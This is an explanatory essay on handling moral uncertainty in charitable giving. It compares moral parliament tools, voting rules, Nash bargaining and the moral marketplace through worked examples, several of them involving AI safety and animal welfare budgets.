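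Real parliaments offer little guidance on how to design a moral parliament, since they differ from one another in almost every respect. Theorists have also shown that every voting method has at least one important defect. Newberry and Ord suggest that designing the best moral parliament may be about as hard as designing the best form of government. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use formal bargaining theory to study the parliamentary idea.

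Newberry and Ord still think the parliament may be easier to use than MEC. Someone who can't put a number on how wrong an action is under a theory may be able to imagine what the theory's delegates would fight for and what they would concede. This might bring people closer to the right answer than a calculation would. But two people with the same credences could imagine different outcomes to the negotiations, and a funder could imagine whichever outcome it already preferred.

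### A parliament in software

Users of a computer model at least have to write their assumptions down. Rethink Priorities built one called the Moral Parliament Tool, in which users choose worldviews and projects, assign seats, pick a decision rule and see how the parliament would divide the money.

A worldview in the tool is narrower than in Karnofsky's sense. It covers only values and attitudes to risk, and the tool attaches beliefs about the facts to the projects instead. Each worldview assigns a weight from 0 (no importance) to 1 (full importance) to each of five components.

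| Component | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Beneficiaries | How much humans and various kinds of animals matter |
| Population | How much it matters whether someone is alive now, will exist soon or will exist later |
| Effect type | Creating good things or preventing bad ones |
| Value type | Pleasure and pain, flourishing, or justice and equity |
| Risk | How far to avoid failure and harm when trying to do good |

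For example, the tool's Kantian worldview gives full weight to humans and none to other animals. It counts justice and equity but not pleasure or pain, puts avoiding harm well ahead of doing good, and is strongly risk-averse.

The tool's 19 projects are hypothetical, though some resemble real charities. They include a tuberculosis programme, cash transfers, shrimp welfare, work on AI, and a group called Artists without Borders. Each project has a scale, which is roughly how much good it would do, if it succeeded, in the view of someone who fully valued all its effects. Other settings specify how the benefits are divided, such as 90% to humans and 10% to birds and mammals, and how likely the project is to achieve nothing, succeed spectacularly or backfire.

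Leaving risk aside, the score that worldview i gives to project x is

Vᵢ(x) = S(x) × Bᵢ(x) × Pᵢ(x) × Eᵢ(x) × Tᵢ(x).

S is the project's scale. The other letters stand for beneficiaries, population, effect type and value type. The tool calculates each of these four by multiplying the share of the project's benefits in each category by the worldview's weight for that category, then adding the results.

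Suppose an AI safety project has a scale of 1,000 and benefits only humans, with 10% of the benefits going to people alive now and 90% to future people. Under a worldview that gives full weight to everything, the project scores 1,000. Under one that differs only in giving no weight to future people, it scores 1,000 × 0.1 = 100. A health charity with a scale of 200 that helps only people alive now scores 200 under both, so the AI project ranks higher under the first worldview and the charity ranks higher under the second.

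### Eight ways to decide

Clatterbuck, Fischer and colleagues' *Moral Parliament Tool for Allocating Healthcare Resources* lists eight rules the tool can use to turn these scores into a decision.

| Rule | How it decides |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | The worldview with the most seats gets the division of money it likes best |
| MEC | The division with the highest total score wins, after weighting each worldview by its seats |
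| Maximin | The winner is the division that does most for whichever worldview is least satisfied |
| Approval voting | Delegates approve every division that scores above a threshold, and the one with the most approvals wins |
| Borda voting | Delegates give a project more points the higher they rank it, and the project with the most points gets everything |
| Ranked-choice voting | If no project has a majority of first choices, the lowest drops out and its votes pass to those delegates' next choices, until one has a majority |
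| Moral marketplace | Each worldview spends a share of the budget equal to its share of the seats |
| Nash bargaining | The worldviews start from the marketplace result and can move to a division that improves on it |

Proportional-chances voting is not on the list. Nash bargaining comes closest to the negotiations that Newberry and Ord had in mind.

The three voting rules can disagree even about a simple choice. Suppose 100 delegates have to pick one project. Forty rank AI safety first, pandemic preparedness second and shrimp welfare third. Another 35 rank shrimp first, pandemics second and AI third. The remaining 25 rank pandemics first, shrimp second and AI third.

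Under ranked-choice voting, pandemics drops out with only 25 first choices. Its votes pass to shrimp, which beats AI by 60 to 40. But 65 delegates prefer pandemics to shrimp, and 60 prefer pandemics to AI. A Borda vote with two points for a first choice and one for a second gives pandemics 125 points, shrimp 95 and AI 80. Under approval voting, the user who sets the approval threshold can determine the winner. Pandemics wins with 100 approvals if delegates approve their top two projects, and AI wins with 40 if they approve only their favourite.

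Clatterbuck and colleagues tested the rules on an imaginary local government's grant for fighting COVID-19, with equal seats for six worldviews. MEC gave everything to research on a better vaccine, because the two worldviews that favoured this did so very strongly. Maximin spread the money almost evenly over all five projects. Approval voting divided it between vaccine research and a campaign to promote existing vaccines, although only half the delegates approved of this. My Favourite Theory gave no result, because no worldview had more seats than the rest. When the researchers added delegates who favoured vaccine research, nearly all the rules shifted money towards it. The marketplace and Nash bargaining shifted the least, since minority worldviews still controlled some of the money.

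### A parliament of effective altruists

Rethink Priorities also modelled the effective altruism community, using a 2019 survey. About 67% of respondents identified most with utilitarianism, 12% with other views that judge actions by their consequences, 8% with virtue ethics and 3.5% with deontology, which judges actions by moral rules and duties. The other 9.5% chose something else. A quarter of the utilitarians leaned towards negative utilitarianism, which counts suffering but not pleasure.

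In the model, utilitarians of various kinds held two-thirds of the seats, and a quarter of them were negative utilitarians. Two worldviews that value present and future individuals equally held the largest shares. Worldviews further from utilitarianism held the remaining third, including a large egalitarian group that stood in for people who mainly care about how humans treat animals.

The parliament considered nine projects, three each in global health and development, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. One of the catastrophic risk projects was work on AI.

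| Rule | What it funded |
|---|---|
| My Favourite Theory | Mainly catastrophic risk projects |
| MEC | Shrimp welfare and AI |
| Ranked-choice voting | Only shrimp welfare |
| Approval voting | A mixture of causes, with little for standard global health projects |
| Moral marketplace and Nash bargaining | The widest spread of projects and causes |

The seats and scores were the same in every run, so the differences come entirely from the rules. MEC splits the money between the AI and shrimp projects, while ranked-choice voting can fund only one project and gives AI nothing. Rethink Priorities assumed diminishing returns, which favor spreading money across projects, but found the same general pattern without them. In Rethink Priorities' *AMA* (2024), a public question session, Hayley Clatterbuck called the difference between methods "really striking". She had also come to see animal welfare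 work as unusually robust to uncertainty, because it has both a high chance of making a difference and a huge scale.

The survey is a weak basis for allocating seats. Respondents chose the moral view they identified with most, so the results don't show how uncertain each person was. Someone 55% confident in utilitarianism counts the same as someone who is certain of it. The survey also provides little information about how people divide their concern between animals and humans, or between present and future people, and these divisions matter most for AI safety. Rethink Priorities filled the gaps with its own judgement and describes the survey as only rough guidance.

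### The Cassandra Fund

Rethink Priorities used the Cassandra Fund to test how much a guess about the facts can matter. This imaginary charity raises public awareness of existential threats so that legislators will pass safety laws. At the default settings, its scale is more than 1,000 times that of the tuberculosis programme and more than ten times that of shrimp welfare. But it doesn't rank first under any worldview and ranks sixth under total utilitarianism, presumably because its odds of success in the model are poor. In a parliament with equal seats for every worldview, it does badly under MEC, Nash bargaining and approval voting.

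When Rethink Priorities made the scale ten times larger, many more worldviews strongly favoured the project. MEC and Nash bargaining now favoured it, but approval voting still did not. MEC adds the larger scores to its total. In approval voting, a higher score from a delegate who already approves adds no votes, so the increase matters only if it pushes more delegates over the approval threshold.

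Nobody can estimate the scale of such a project to within a factor of ten. It depends on how long the future will last, how good it will be, and how much credit one charity deserves for saving it. Other settings can matter as much as scale. If the Cassandra Fund has no downsides and a 10% chance of success, about half the worldviews rank it first even at a fairly modest scale. At a large enough scale, almost every worldview except negative utilitarianism ranks Artists without Borders first. Rethink Priorities concluded that, for the moral views popular in effective altruism, the main factual uncertainties matter at least as much as the moral ones.

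The way the tool handles scale may explain part of the Cassandra result. In the earlier example, the AI project scored 100 under the worldview that gives no weight to future people. If a user decides that the future is ten times as valuable and raises the scale to 10,000, that score rises to 1,000, as though the project now helped ten times as many living people. To change only the future benefits, the user would have to set the scale at 9,100 and also cut living people's share from 10% to about 1.1%. A tenfold increase in scale alone can therefore make the project the top choice even under worldviews that give no weight to the future.

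### What the scores take for granted

Rethink Priorities chose the default scales partly so that each worldview would rank the projects in an intuitive order. This makes sense for a teaching tool, but it means the rankings can't count as evidence. If the tool ranks shrimp welfare above tuberculosis treatment for utilitarians, that may only reflect how its developers expected utilitarians to rank them. The team spent many hours discussing the settings and found it hard to agree, because several sets of numbers could be plausible for the same worldview or project.

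The comparison between rules is more useful, because it depends less on whether the projects are realistic. It shows that people who agree on every score and every seat can still disagree completely about where the money should go. It doesn't show how often this happens with real grants. If the same project were best according to most of the worldviews in a parliament, most of the rules would probably select it.

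Deontological views fit the tool poorly. A utilitarian asks how much good a project does, but a deontologist may first ask whether anyone has a right to do it. If a view absolutely forbids lying, no benefit can make up for a campaign that deceives the public. The tool can give such a campaign a low score, but increasing the campaign's scale can always raise that score. Clatterbuck and colleagues acknowledge the problem and think that philosophers' attempts to express deontology in terms of utility may help. In negotiations, deontologists might also refuse to vote for something they consider wrong, even if they would gain a lot in return.

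### Building a custom parliament

A later version lets users edit a spreadsheet to replace the worldviews, projects and components, but not the eight rules. Its parliament for global health charities has the advantage of using some real cost-effectiveness data. Rethink Priorities used GiveWell's estimates for preventive malaria medicine, contraception and the charity MiracleFeet's treatment of clubfoot, and an outside estimate for Heifer International, which gives farm animals to poor families.

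With GiveWell's moral weights alone, MEC gave Heifer about 18% of the money. Heifer received less when an equal number of delegates gave weight to farm animals' suffering, and even less under maximin, which tries to avoid leaving any worldview badly off. Rethink Priorities presents these results only to demonstrate the method.

The same figures show how the tool's numbers can hide an intertheoretic comparison. One worldview in the parliament values raising people's incomes ten times as much as GiveWell does. Rethink Priorities represented this by multiplying the weight for income by ten, but could instead have divided all the other weights by ten, which would express the same priorities. The table compares the two versions for a parliament split equally between this worldview and GiveWell's, ignoring diminishing returns.

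| | Heifer International | MiracleFeet |
|---|---|---|
| GiveWell's weights | 826 | 1,299 |
| Income-focused, with the income weight multiplied by ten | 8,183 | 3,633 |
| Average | 4,505 | 2,466 |
| Income-focused, with the other weights divided by ten | 818 | 363 |
| Average with GiveWell's weights | 822 | 831 |

MEC picks Heifer in the first case and, narrowly, MiracleFeet in the second. Open Philanthropy faced the same problem when it had to choose between human-years and chicken-years as its unit. Ranked-choice and Borda voting give the same result in both cases because they use only each worldview's ranking. The result of approval voting can change unless the user adjusts the threshold along with the scores.

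Another custom parliament includes AI safety directly. Rethink Priorities' *A Moral Parliament Tool for Distributing Movement Building Resources* uses it to consider how to expand the effective altruism movement. The five projects include AI safety videos and fellowships for people moving into AI safety careers. Some of the four worldviews favor a large movement and others a small, committed one, including one that favors a small movement working mainly on AI safety. This parliament represents disagreements about strategy more than about morality. Rethink Priorities assumed that all five projects had similar scales, called that assumption unrealistic, and declined to endorse the results.

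### Use by donors

In a funding request on the platform Manifund, Rethink Priorities reported that people who advise donors were interested in the first version of the tool but had found it too complex to use with their clients. Some donors might not know the moral theories involved, or how to state their credence in them. Rethink Priorities asked for up to a month of staff time to add a short quiz and a simpler interface.

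The Cross-Cause Fund, which Rethink Priorities launched in May 2026, is the closest documented case of a fund working in this way. It pools donations and divides them among other funds in global health, animal welfare and global catastrophic risks. The split comes from a newer model with 14 worldviews and a credence in each. The model estimates every fund's effects in six periods, from the next five years to more than 500 years away, and under eight attitudes to risk, rather than giving each project a single scale. It also accounts for each fund's diminishing returns, and its recommended split assumes a budget of $200 million.

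A reader asked whether the results would change greatly if a worldview gave any weight to the period beyond 500 years. Rethink Priorities confirmed that they could, because most of the expected benefit of preventing an existential catastrophe lies that far ahead. It added that the effect on the final split is limited because some of the 14 worldviews give the distant future no weight. This is true only if the rule for combining the worldviews limits each one's influence. In a plain average of raw scores, the few worldviews that count the distant future would still determine almost all of the result.

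Donors who disagree with the recommended split can enter their own values in Rethink Priorities' *Donor Compass*, a quiz of the kind proposed in the funding request. Rethink Priorities advises most donors to use its default. Another reader complained that the quiz had no option between ignoring animals and valuing a shrimp at 0.1% of a human. Rethink Priorities replied that it had simplified the quiz after early testing and that people with detailed views could use the advanced mode. The staff who write the options still influence the outcome, as whoever sets the agenda does in a parliament.

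Other donors have used parliamentary voting rules without imaginary delegates. In the *Donation Election (2025)*, users of the Effective Altruism Forum contributed to a shared fund and chose the recipients by ranked-choice voting. As in the S-process, nobody had to assign credences to moral views, but a view that few voters held had little influence.

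## Bargaining between moral theories

The delegates in a moral parliament negotiate before they vote, but anyone using the model has to guess what they would agree to. Economists have formulas for the outcome of negotiations, and Greaves and Cotton-Barratt apply the best-known one to moral uncertainty. They imagine a representative for each moral theory, choose what would happen if the representatives failed to agree, and calculate the deal they would reach.

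### The Nash bargaining solution

The formula comes from the mathematician John Nash. Call the outcome without a deal d, the disagreement point, and let pᵢ and Vᵢ(x) stand for credence and choiceworthiness as before. The representatives consider only options that are at least as good as d on every theory. From these they choose the x with the highest

[V₁(x) − V₁(d)]^p₁ × [V₂(x) − V₂(d)]^p₂ × … × [Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(d)]^pₙ.

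Each bracket is one theory's gain from the deal. The formula multiplies the gains, so it favours deals that leave no theory with very little. If two theories have equal credence, a deal with gains of 4 and 4 scores higher than one with gains of 2 and 6, since 4 × 4 = 16 and 2 × 6 = 12. But if the theory that gains 6 has 75% of the credence, the uneven deal scores higher, because 2^0.25 × 6^0.75 is about 4.6 and 4^0.25 × 4^0.75 is 4.

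Nash showed in 1950 that the version with equal weights is the only solution that meets four conditions:

- **Scale invariance:** multiplying one party's scores by a positive number, or adding a constant to them, does not change the deal.
- **Pareto optimality:** no available alternative is better for one party and at least as good for the others.
- **Symmetry:** parties with the same scores and the same disagreement point do equally well.
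- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** removing an option that the parties would not have chosen does not change the deal.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt replace the equal weights with credences, so symmetry no longer holds when the credences differ. An advantage of using credences as exponents is that listing a theory twice doesn't change the result. If someone splits a theory with 50% credence into identical copies with 20% and 30%, a gain of g contributes g^0.2 × g^0.3 = g^0.5, as before.

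Because of scale invariance, the representatives need no exchange rate between theories. If all of theory 2's scores are multiplied by a million, every option's product grows by the same factor, so the same option still wins. A religion with a tiny credence therefore gains no bargaining power just because its supposed stakes are astronomical. Under MEC, multiplying theory 2's scores this way could let it determine every decision.

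In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) defends this resistance to fanaticism with two choices, each between saving one life for certain and taking a gamble. The first gamble has a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. The second is certain to convert someone to a religion that has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and if it is true, the conversion is worth a billion lives. Under MEC, each gamble is worth 1,000 lives. Plant thinks it reasonable to take the first gamble but not the second, because saving lives certainly has value while the conversion is probably worthless. People who think moral and factual doubt should be treated the same way will reject this distinction.

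Bargaining doesn't fully protect against fanaticism. Suppose a theory with 99% credence scores option A at 10, option B at 5 and no deal at −991, while a theory with 1% credence scores them at 0, 10 and −1. Relative to no deal, A and B are nearly equal gains of 1,001 and 996 on the main theory, but gains of 1 and 11 on the minor theory. The Nash solution is B, which scores higher on the minor theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that bargaining resists fanaticism better than MEC but can still produce it when failing to agree would be disastrous on the main theory.

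### Choosing the disagreement point

When two people haggle over a car, the disagreement point (the outcome if they fail to agree) is that the seller keeps the car. Moral theories bargain only metaphorically, so there is no fact about what their disagreement point is. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt suggest choosing whichever one gives satisfactory results, and discuss three candidates.

| Disagreement point | What happens without a deal |
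|---|---|
| Anti-utopia | Each theory gets the worst score that any available option has on it |
| Random dictator | A lottery with odds equal to the credences picks one representative, who decides |
| Doing nothing | The decision-maker does nothing |

The choice can determine who gets a grant. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt describe a grantmaker, Abdullah, who has four applications and is unsure whether all sentient animals matter or only humans do.

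| Application | All-species utilitarianism | Humans-only utilitarianism |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor people | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
| Local eradication of a disease | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

The migraine application is not a serious contender, so it shouldn't affect the choice between the others, but it does if the credences are equal and the disagreement point is anti-utopia. Without it, the worst scores are 10 and 0, and disease eradication wins with (15 − 10) × (9 − 0) = 45, while cash transfers score zero. With it, the worst scores are −50 and 0, and cash transfers win with 60 × 10 = 600, against 65 × 9 = 585 for disease eradication.

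The hopeless application for migraine research weakens the bargaining position of the animals' representative, who now has far more to lose if the talks fail. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt address this by ignoring any option if another is better according to at least one theory and no worse according to the rest. This rule removes the migraine research before anyone looks for the worst scores.

The same weakness can affect anyone who fears a very bad outcome. John (2025) argues in *Deep Democracy as a promising target for positive AGI futures* that giving everyone a say would protect against one mistaken moral theory controlling the future. A commenter who had helped build Nash bargaining into a moral parliament tool warned that the results depend heavily on the starting point. In the commenter's example, one worldview cares about suffering everywhere and another cares only about its own locality.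 Compared with the world's present course, option A is worth 2 to the first worldview and 10 to the second, while option B is worth 4 and 6. Multiplying the gains gives 20 for A and 24 for B, so B wins. But if the bargaining starts from the worst possible outcome, which is 10,000 points lower for the first worldview and 2 points lower for the second, the gains become 10,002 and 12 for A and 10,004 and 8 for B, and A wins easily. The first worldview's preference for B hardly counts, because both options avoid the disaster it most wants to prevent.

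### How it compares with MEC

The option with the highest Nash product also has the highest value of

p₁ log[V₁(x) − V₁(d)] + p₂ log[V₂(x) − V₂(d)] + … + pₙ log[Vₙ(x) − Vₙ(d)].

The Nash solution is like MEC, except that further gains on a theory count for less once it has gained a lot. The two methods often agree. Suppose one theory scores three options at 1, 0.7 and 0, another scores them at 0, 0.7 and 1, and the disagreement point is 0 on both. Either method picks the second option, the compromise, if credence in the first theory is between 30% and 70%. At 80%, MEC picks the first theory's favourite, while the Nash solution is a lottery with a one-third chance of that favourite and a two-thirds chance of the compromise.

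Greaves and Cotton-Barratt see these lotteries as a problem. A donor with equal credence in a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare might want to give half the money to each cause. If returns do not diminish, bargaining from anti-utopia supports this split no more strongly than it supports tossing a coin for the whole sum, because a half chance of all the money is worth the same on each theory as half the money for certain. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who like splitting their donations would be equally happy with the coin toss.

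In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively preferred a version of MEC that first rescales the theories statistically. This version avoids the coin tosses and needs no deeper comparison of value between theories. In the paper published in 2024, they instead called it an open question which method is better.

### The moral marketplace

Kaczmarek and colleagues base the disagreement point on ownership. In their moral marketplace, each theory's representative owns a share of the money equal to the credence in that theory, and can spend it or make deals with the others. Without a deal, each spends its own share, so the disagreement point is the proportional split. The Nash formula matters only when some deal would improve on that split.

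Two co-authors, Plant and Lloyd, published earlier versions separately in 2022. Plant gave an informal sketch that relied on everyday intuitions about bargaining. Lloyd built a formal model in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* and acknowledged that Karnofsky's posts on worldview diversification had anticipated some of its ideas. Lloyd argues for ownership on the grounds that markets settle disputes between people who want to use the same scarce resources differently, and a morally uncertain donor has a similar problem. This appealing analogy assumes that credence should work like property, which is close to assuming the proportional split.

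In one of Plant's examples, a donor has 60% credence in total utilitarianism, on which reducing existential risks such as unsafe AI is hundreds of times as cost-effective as fighting poverty. The other 40% is in a view on which making people happy matters but creating happy people does not, and which favours fighting poverty. Under MEC, the donor gives everything to reducing existential risk, and Plant expects the same result even at 1% credence in total utilitarianism. In the marketplace, the donor gives it 60% in the first case and 1% in the second. Plant points out that the marketplace also stops people who find longtermism at all credible from ignoring it altogether.

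Kaczmarek and colleagues call the earlier choice between deworming and soup kitchens **Torn Up**. The donor, Jane, has 60% credence in the first theory and 40% in the second.

| How Jane divides her money | Pro-deworming theory | Pro-soup-kitchen theory | Average weighted by credence |
|---|---|---|---|
| All to deworming | 500 | 100 | 340 |
| 60% deworming, 40% soup kitchens | 340 | 260 | 308 |
| All to soup kitchens | 100 | 500 | 260 |

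MEC picks the option in the top row. In the marketplace, moving 1% of the money to deworming adds four points under one theory and removes four under the other. No trade helps both representatives, so the split stays at 60/40.

By MEC's standard the split loses 32 points, but this figure depends on the exchange rate between the two theories' scores. Doubling all the pro-soup-kitchen theory's scores leaves its priorities unchanged but makes the weighted average 380 for deworming and 460 for soup kitchens. MEC then moves Jane's entire fortune from deworming to the soup kitchens, while the marketplace still splits it 60/40.

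Lloyd shows that the other disagreement points can penalise risk-averse theories. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a risk-averse theory that favours global health and 40% in a risk-neutral theory that favours future generations. On the health theory, the value of a donation rises with the square root of the amount, so its representative would accept 36% of the money for certain instead of a 60% chance of getting it all. If the disagreement point is the random dictator, the Nash solution therefore gives global health only about half the money. The marketplace involves no lottery, so global health keeps its 60%.

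**Procreation.** Here Jane is the donor whose equal split between total utilitarianism and anti-natalism pays for fertility and contraception programmes that cancel out. Let f, c and m be the shares of her money that go to fertility, contraception and malaria nets. Kaczmarek and colleagues score the result as

total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each representative spends alone, f and c are both 0.5 and both theories score 0. If everything goes to nets, both score 3. The Nash product is (3m + z)(3m − z) = 9m² − z², where z is 10f − 10c, and it is highest when m is 1 and z is 0. The representatives therefore put all the money into nets, although each thinks their own programme does more than three times as much good per dollar as nets.

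MEC also favors the nets, but only while the two scales match. Multiplying the anti-natalist scores by ten changes the average to −45f + 45c + 16.5m, and MEC then allocates everything to contraception.

Unequal credences make the deal smaller. At 90% utilitarian and 10% anti-natalist, the scores are 8 and −8 if each side spends alone, so the utilitarian representative would refuse to put the whole budget into nets. Plant suggests that a much stronger side might prefer to tolerate a little opposition, leaving each side to spend alone. But in this case both sides still gain from a partial deal in which each moves 10% of the total budget to nets, raising the scores to 8.6 and −7.4.

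The Nash solution is close to that deal, but it depends on which formula the representatives use. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the one with equal weights, so credence affects the deal only through what each side owns, and nets get about 22% of the money. With credences as exponents, nets get about 17%. The equal-weight formula brings back the problem of counting theories, because listing anti-natalism as two identical theories with 5% credence each raises the nets' share to about 24%. Kaczmarek and colleagues consider the difference between the formulas unimportant for their purposes, which is true of their examples but not of every budget.

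Nash's formula also requires each theory to value a gamble at the average of its possible results. Some theories don't, including those that give extra weight to the worst case and some forms of deontology. Lloyd therefore has the representatives rank the acceptable deals and choose the one whose worst ranking from any representative is highest. If three representatives rank deals in the orders X-Y-Z, Z-Y-X and Y-X-Z, they choose Y, which nobody ranks last. This method works for more theories but doesn't account for how much better one deal is than another.

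Bargaining also makes it hard to explain why a funder should pay for research into moral questions. Each representative is already certain of their own theory, so research can only move money between them. Representatives who expect to lose credence will oppose it. If nobody can predict which way the credences will move, each representative's expected share stays the same, and risk-neutral representatives have no reason to pay. Plant leaves the problem open, while Lloyd changes what the representatives believe so that moral information can have value.

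### Choices that money cannot divide

For all-or-nothing choices, Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a lottery in which each representative's chance of making the decision equals the credence in their theory. The representatives can make deals before the draw.

In one example, giraffes are stuck in one flooding mineshaft and canaries in another. The rescuer has equal credence in Peter Singer's view, which counts the animals equally, and Shelly Kagan's, which counts a canary a quarter as much as a giraffe.

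| | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
|---|---|---|
| Save all the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save all the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither shaft and save some of each | 16 | 8 |

Singer's representative would save the canaries and Kagan's would save the giraffes, so the lottery is worth 15 on Singer's view and 7.5 on Kagan's. Blocking neither shaft is better than the lottery on both views, so the representatives agree to do that before the draw.

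Sometimes no compromise between moral theories is possible. Suppose someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a runaway trolley to save two people, and 90% in one that forbids it. Deciding by a lottery weighted by credence would mean a 10% chance of pushing him. Newberry and Ord object that whether an action is appropriate shouldn't depend on a random draw. The lottery can instead be imaginary, as in their parliament, so that the option most likely to win is chosen and the man isn't pushed. Kaczmarek and colleagues don't settle whether the lottery should be real or imaginary. One of them finds the real lottery plausible, and another finds it wildly unattractive.

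A funder that avoids the lottery reduces the minority theory's influence. Suppose the funder's credences in two theories are 60/40 and it faces ten separate yes-or-no decisions on which they disagree. With real lotteries, about four of the decisions would follow the minority theory. If the funder always takes the likelier option, none will, and the minority theory loses most of the proportional influence that motivated the marketplace. It would have more influence if the funder treated the ten decisions as a package, as in a parliament that votes on several grants together.

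### One decision or several

Whether decisions are combined can matter more than the credences. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show this with a case called Two Binary Choices. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to support homeless people or to reduce extinction risk. She has equal credence in total utilitarianism, which gives far more weight to the choice about the money, and a common-sense theory, which gives far more weight to not killing.

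| | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense theory |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, fund extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, fund extinction risk | 9 | 9 |
| Kill one, fund homeless support | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, fund homeless support | −10 | 10 |

If Jenny treats the decisions separately, each is a direct conflict between equally credible theories, and the Nash solution is to toss a coin for each. On average she scores 0 on both theories. She also has a one-in-four chance of killing someone and funding homeless support, which is nearly the worst result on both theories.

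If Jenny combines the decisions, the utilitarian representative can concede the one about killing in exchange for the one about money. Jenny then lets two people die and funds work on extinction risk, a combination that scores 9 on both theories. Extinction risk work gets the $1 million for certain because she considered an unrelated question about killing at the same time.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this the problem of small worlds. Ideally, the representatives would bargain over everything Jenny will ever decide, but nobody could work that out, and any smaller set of decisions seems arbitrary. MEC avoids the problem if the theories share a scale and the decisions don't affect each other. Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that versions of MEC that rescale the theories have a similar problem. If Jenny rescales the theories separately for each decision, they tie both times. MEC therefore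 has a clear advantage here only if people can really compare value across theories.

Their own answer, which they call decisionism, is that the options in a bargain should be the plans a person can decide on at that moment. Jenny can easily settle both questions at once, so she should combine them, but she need not consider a complete plan for the rest of her life because she can't decide on one.

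This gives the right answer for Jenny, and it fits Plant's example of a student with 40% credence in a theory that prioritises existential risk and 60% in one that prioritises poverty. Dividing career and donations separately in these proportions would mean spending 40% of a career on AI safety and the rest on international development, with little success in either. If the student can plan both together, it might be better to specialise in one field and donate mainly to the other.

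Decisionism is less helpful for institutions. A foundation can decide on a single grant, a year's budget or a ten-year strategy. If it has to bargain over the largest plan it can decide on, the right grant depends partly on how good its planners are. Hiring more strategists might then give it a reason to move money from homelessness to extinction risk, even though its moral views and the facts about both causes have not changed. Kaczmarek and colleagues do not define what it takes to be able to decide on a plan, and are only cautiously optimistic about the approach.

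Lloyd's model also lets representatives make contracts about future choices. Suppose one theory values a unit of spending on three projects at 10, 2 and 1, and an equally credible theory values it at 1, 2 and 10. The donor has 100 units now, for the first or second project, and will have 100 later, for the second or third. If each representative spends its half alone, each theory scores 750. If they agree to put everything into the first project now and the third later, each scores 1,100. A donor with rigid annual budgets would miss this kind of gain across years.

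Contracts become harder to apply when circumstances change. In another of Lloyd's cases, a donor has 100 units now and a 20% chance of 100 more later. One representative lets a second direct all the spending now. In return, the second agrees that if the extra money comes, it will shift about 25 units away from a project that is very harmful according to the first representative's theory. Lloyd argues that if the money comes, the donor should instead follow the deal the representatives would have made had they known it was coming, which shifts only about five units. Otherwise, the spending would still depend on what the donor didn't know earlier.

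But the first theory lost 50 points through the concession, and a 20% chance of shifting five units is worth only about 17 points to it. A representative who foresaw the revision would refuse the trade. Open Philanthropy's fairness agreements took the opposite approach, holding worldviews to the terms that would have been agreed before anyone knew the facts.

### Who has to compensate whom

The disagreement point also determines what each side may do without the other's consent. Suppose a funder has equal credence in a longtermist view and a suffering-focused view. Spending the whole budget on alignment research scores 10 on the longtermist view and −4 on the suffering-focused view. Spending it all on research to prevent suffering scores 0 on the longtermist view and 10 on the suffering-focused view. Scores are proportional to spending.

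In the marketplace, the longtermist representative owns half the budget and spends it on alignment. The suffering-focused view loses two points as a result, but its representative can stop the spending only by offering something in return. That representative has nothing to offer, because the longtermist gains only from alignment spending, so the budget stays at 50/50.

If the disagreement point is doing nothing, the longtermist needs the other representative's consent. Any deal has to score at least 0 on the suffering-focused view, so research to prevent suffering has to make up for the harm that alignment work does on that view. The Nash solution gives 36% to alignment and 64% to preventing suffering. Starting from inaction is like applying the weak unanimity screen to the whole budget, so a grant that is harmful on one view can still go ahead if another grant compensates for it.

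Both starting points favour some representatives over others. According to the comment on John's essay, anyone who is happy with the fallback has extra bargaining power. If the fallback were no future at all, it would be hard to strike any bargain with an anti-natalist. If bargaining starts from separate shares, representatives who already have good projects of their own rarely gain from a deal. This helps explain why Nash bargaining and the marketplace gave similar results in Rethink Priorities' tool.

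Sometimes one representative is indifferent to the outcome. Kaczmarek and colleagues imagine George, who is saving for a car. He is confident in a common-sense theory that permits him to buy it, but he also has some credence in Singer's view that he should give the money to save a child. The common-sense representative doesn't mind whether George donates, and Singer's representative can't offer it anything in return for a donation. Kaczmarek and colleagues conclude that George may donate everything or only the share that matches his credence in Singer's view.

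Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's advice to judge a disagreement point by its results doesn't settle the alignment case, because the two sides disagree about which results are good. The market analogy doesn't settle it either, because ordinary ownership seldom includes a right to harm other people with what you own, and the suffering-focused representative could say that alignment spending harms others.

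## One AI safety budget under each rule

The disagreement point and the choice between bargaining, averaging and a unanimity screen can each change where a lot of AI safety money goes. This section works through a single budget to show how large the differences are. The foundation, its $100 million, its credences and its scores are all invented.

The foundation has 50% credence in total utilitarianism, 30% in the view that counts only people alive now (the present-people view) and 20% in a suffering-focused view. It can fund four kinds of work. The table shows how many points $1 million spent on each kind is worth under each view, compared with funding nothing.

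| Project | Total utilitarian | Present-people | Suffering-focused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment research to prevent extinction | 10 | 4 | −4 |
| Research on preventing mass suffering | 1 | 0 | 10 |
| Protection from the harms AI does today | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Security work, such as stopping thieves from copying powerful AI models | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Alignment is harmful on this suffering-focused view. Security is good on every view, but it isn't the top choice on any of them. Returns are constant for now, so the hundredth million does as much good as the first.

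### What each rule funds

| Rule | Alignment | Suffering prevention | Present harms | Security | Total points (utilitarian, present-people, suffering-focused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict screen | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 300, 300, 300 |
| Weak screen | 0 | Open | Open | Open | Depends on the choice |
| MEC | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000, 400, −400 |
| Proportional split | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 520, 500, 0 |
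| Moral marketplace | 50 | 20 | 30 | 0 | 520, 500, 0 |
| Nash bargaining from "nothing is funded" | 48 | 41 | 11 | 0 | 520, 300, 221 |

Amounts are in millions of dollars.

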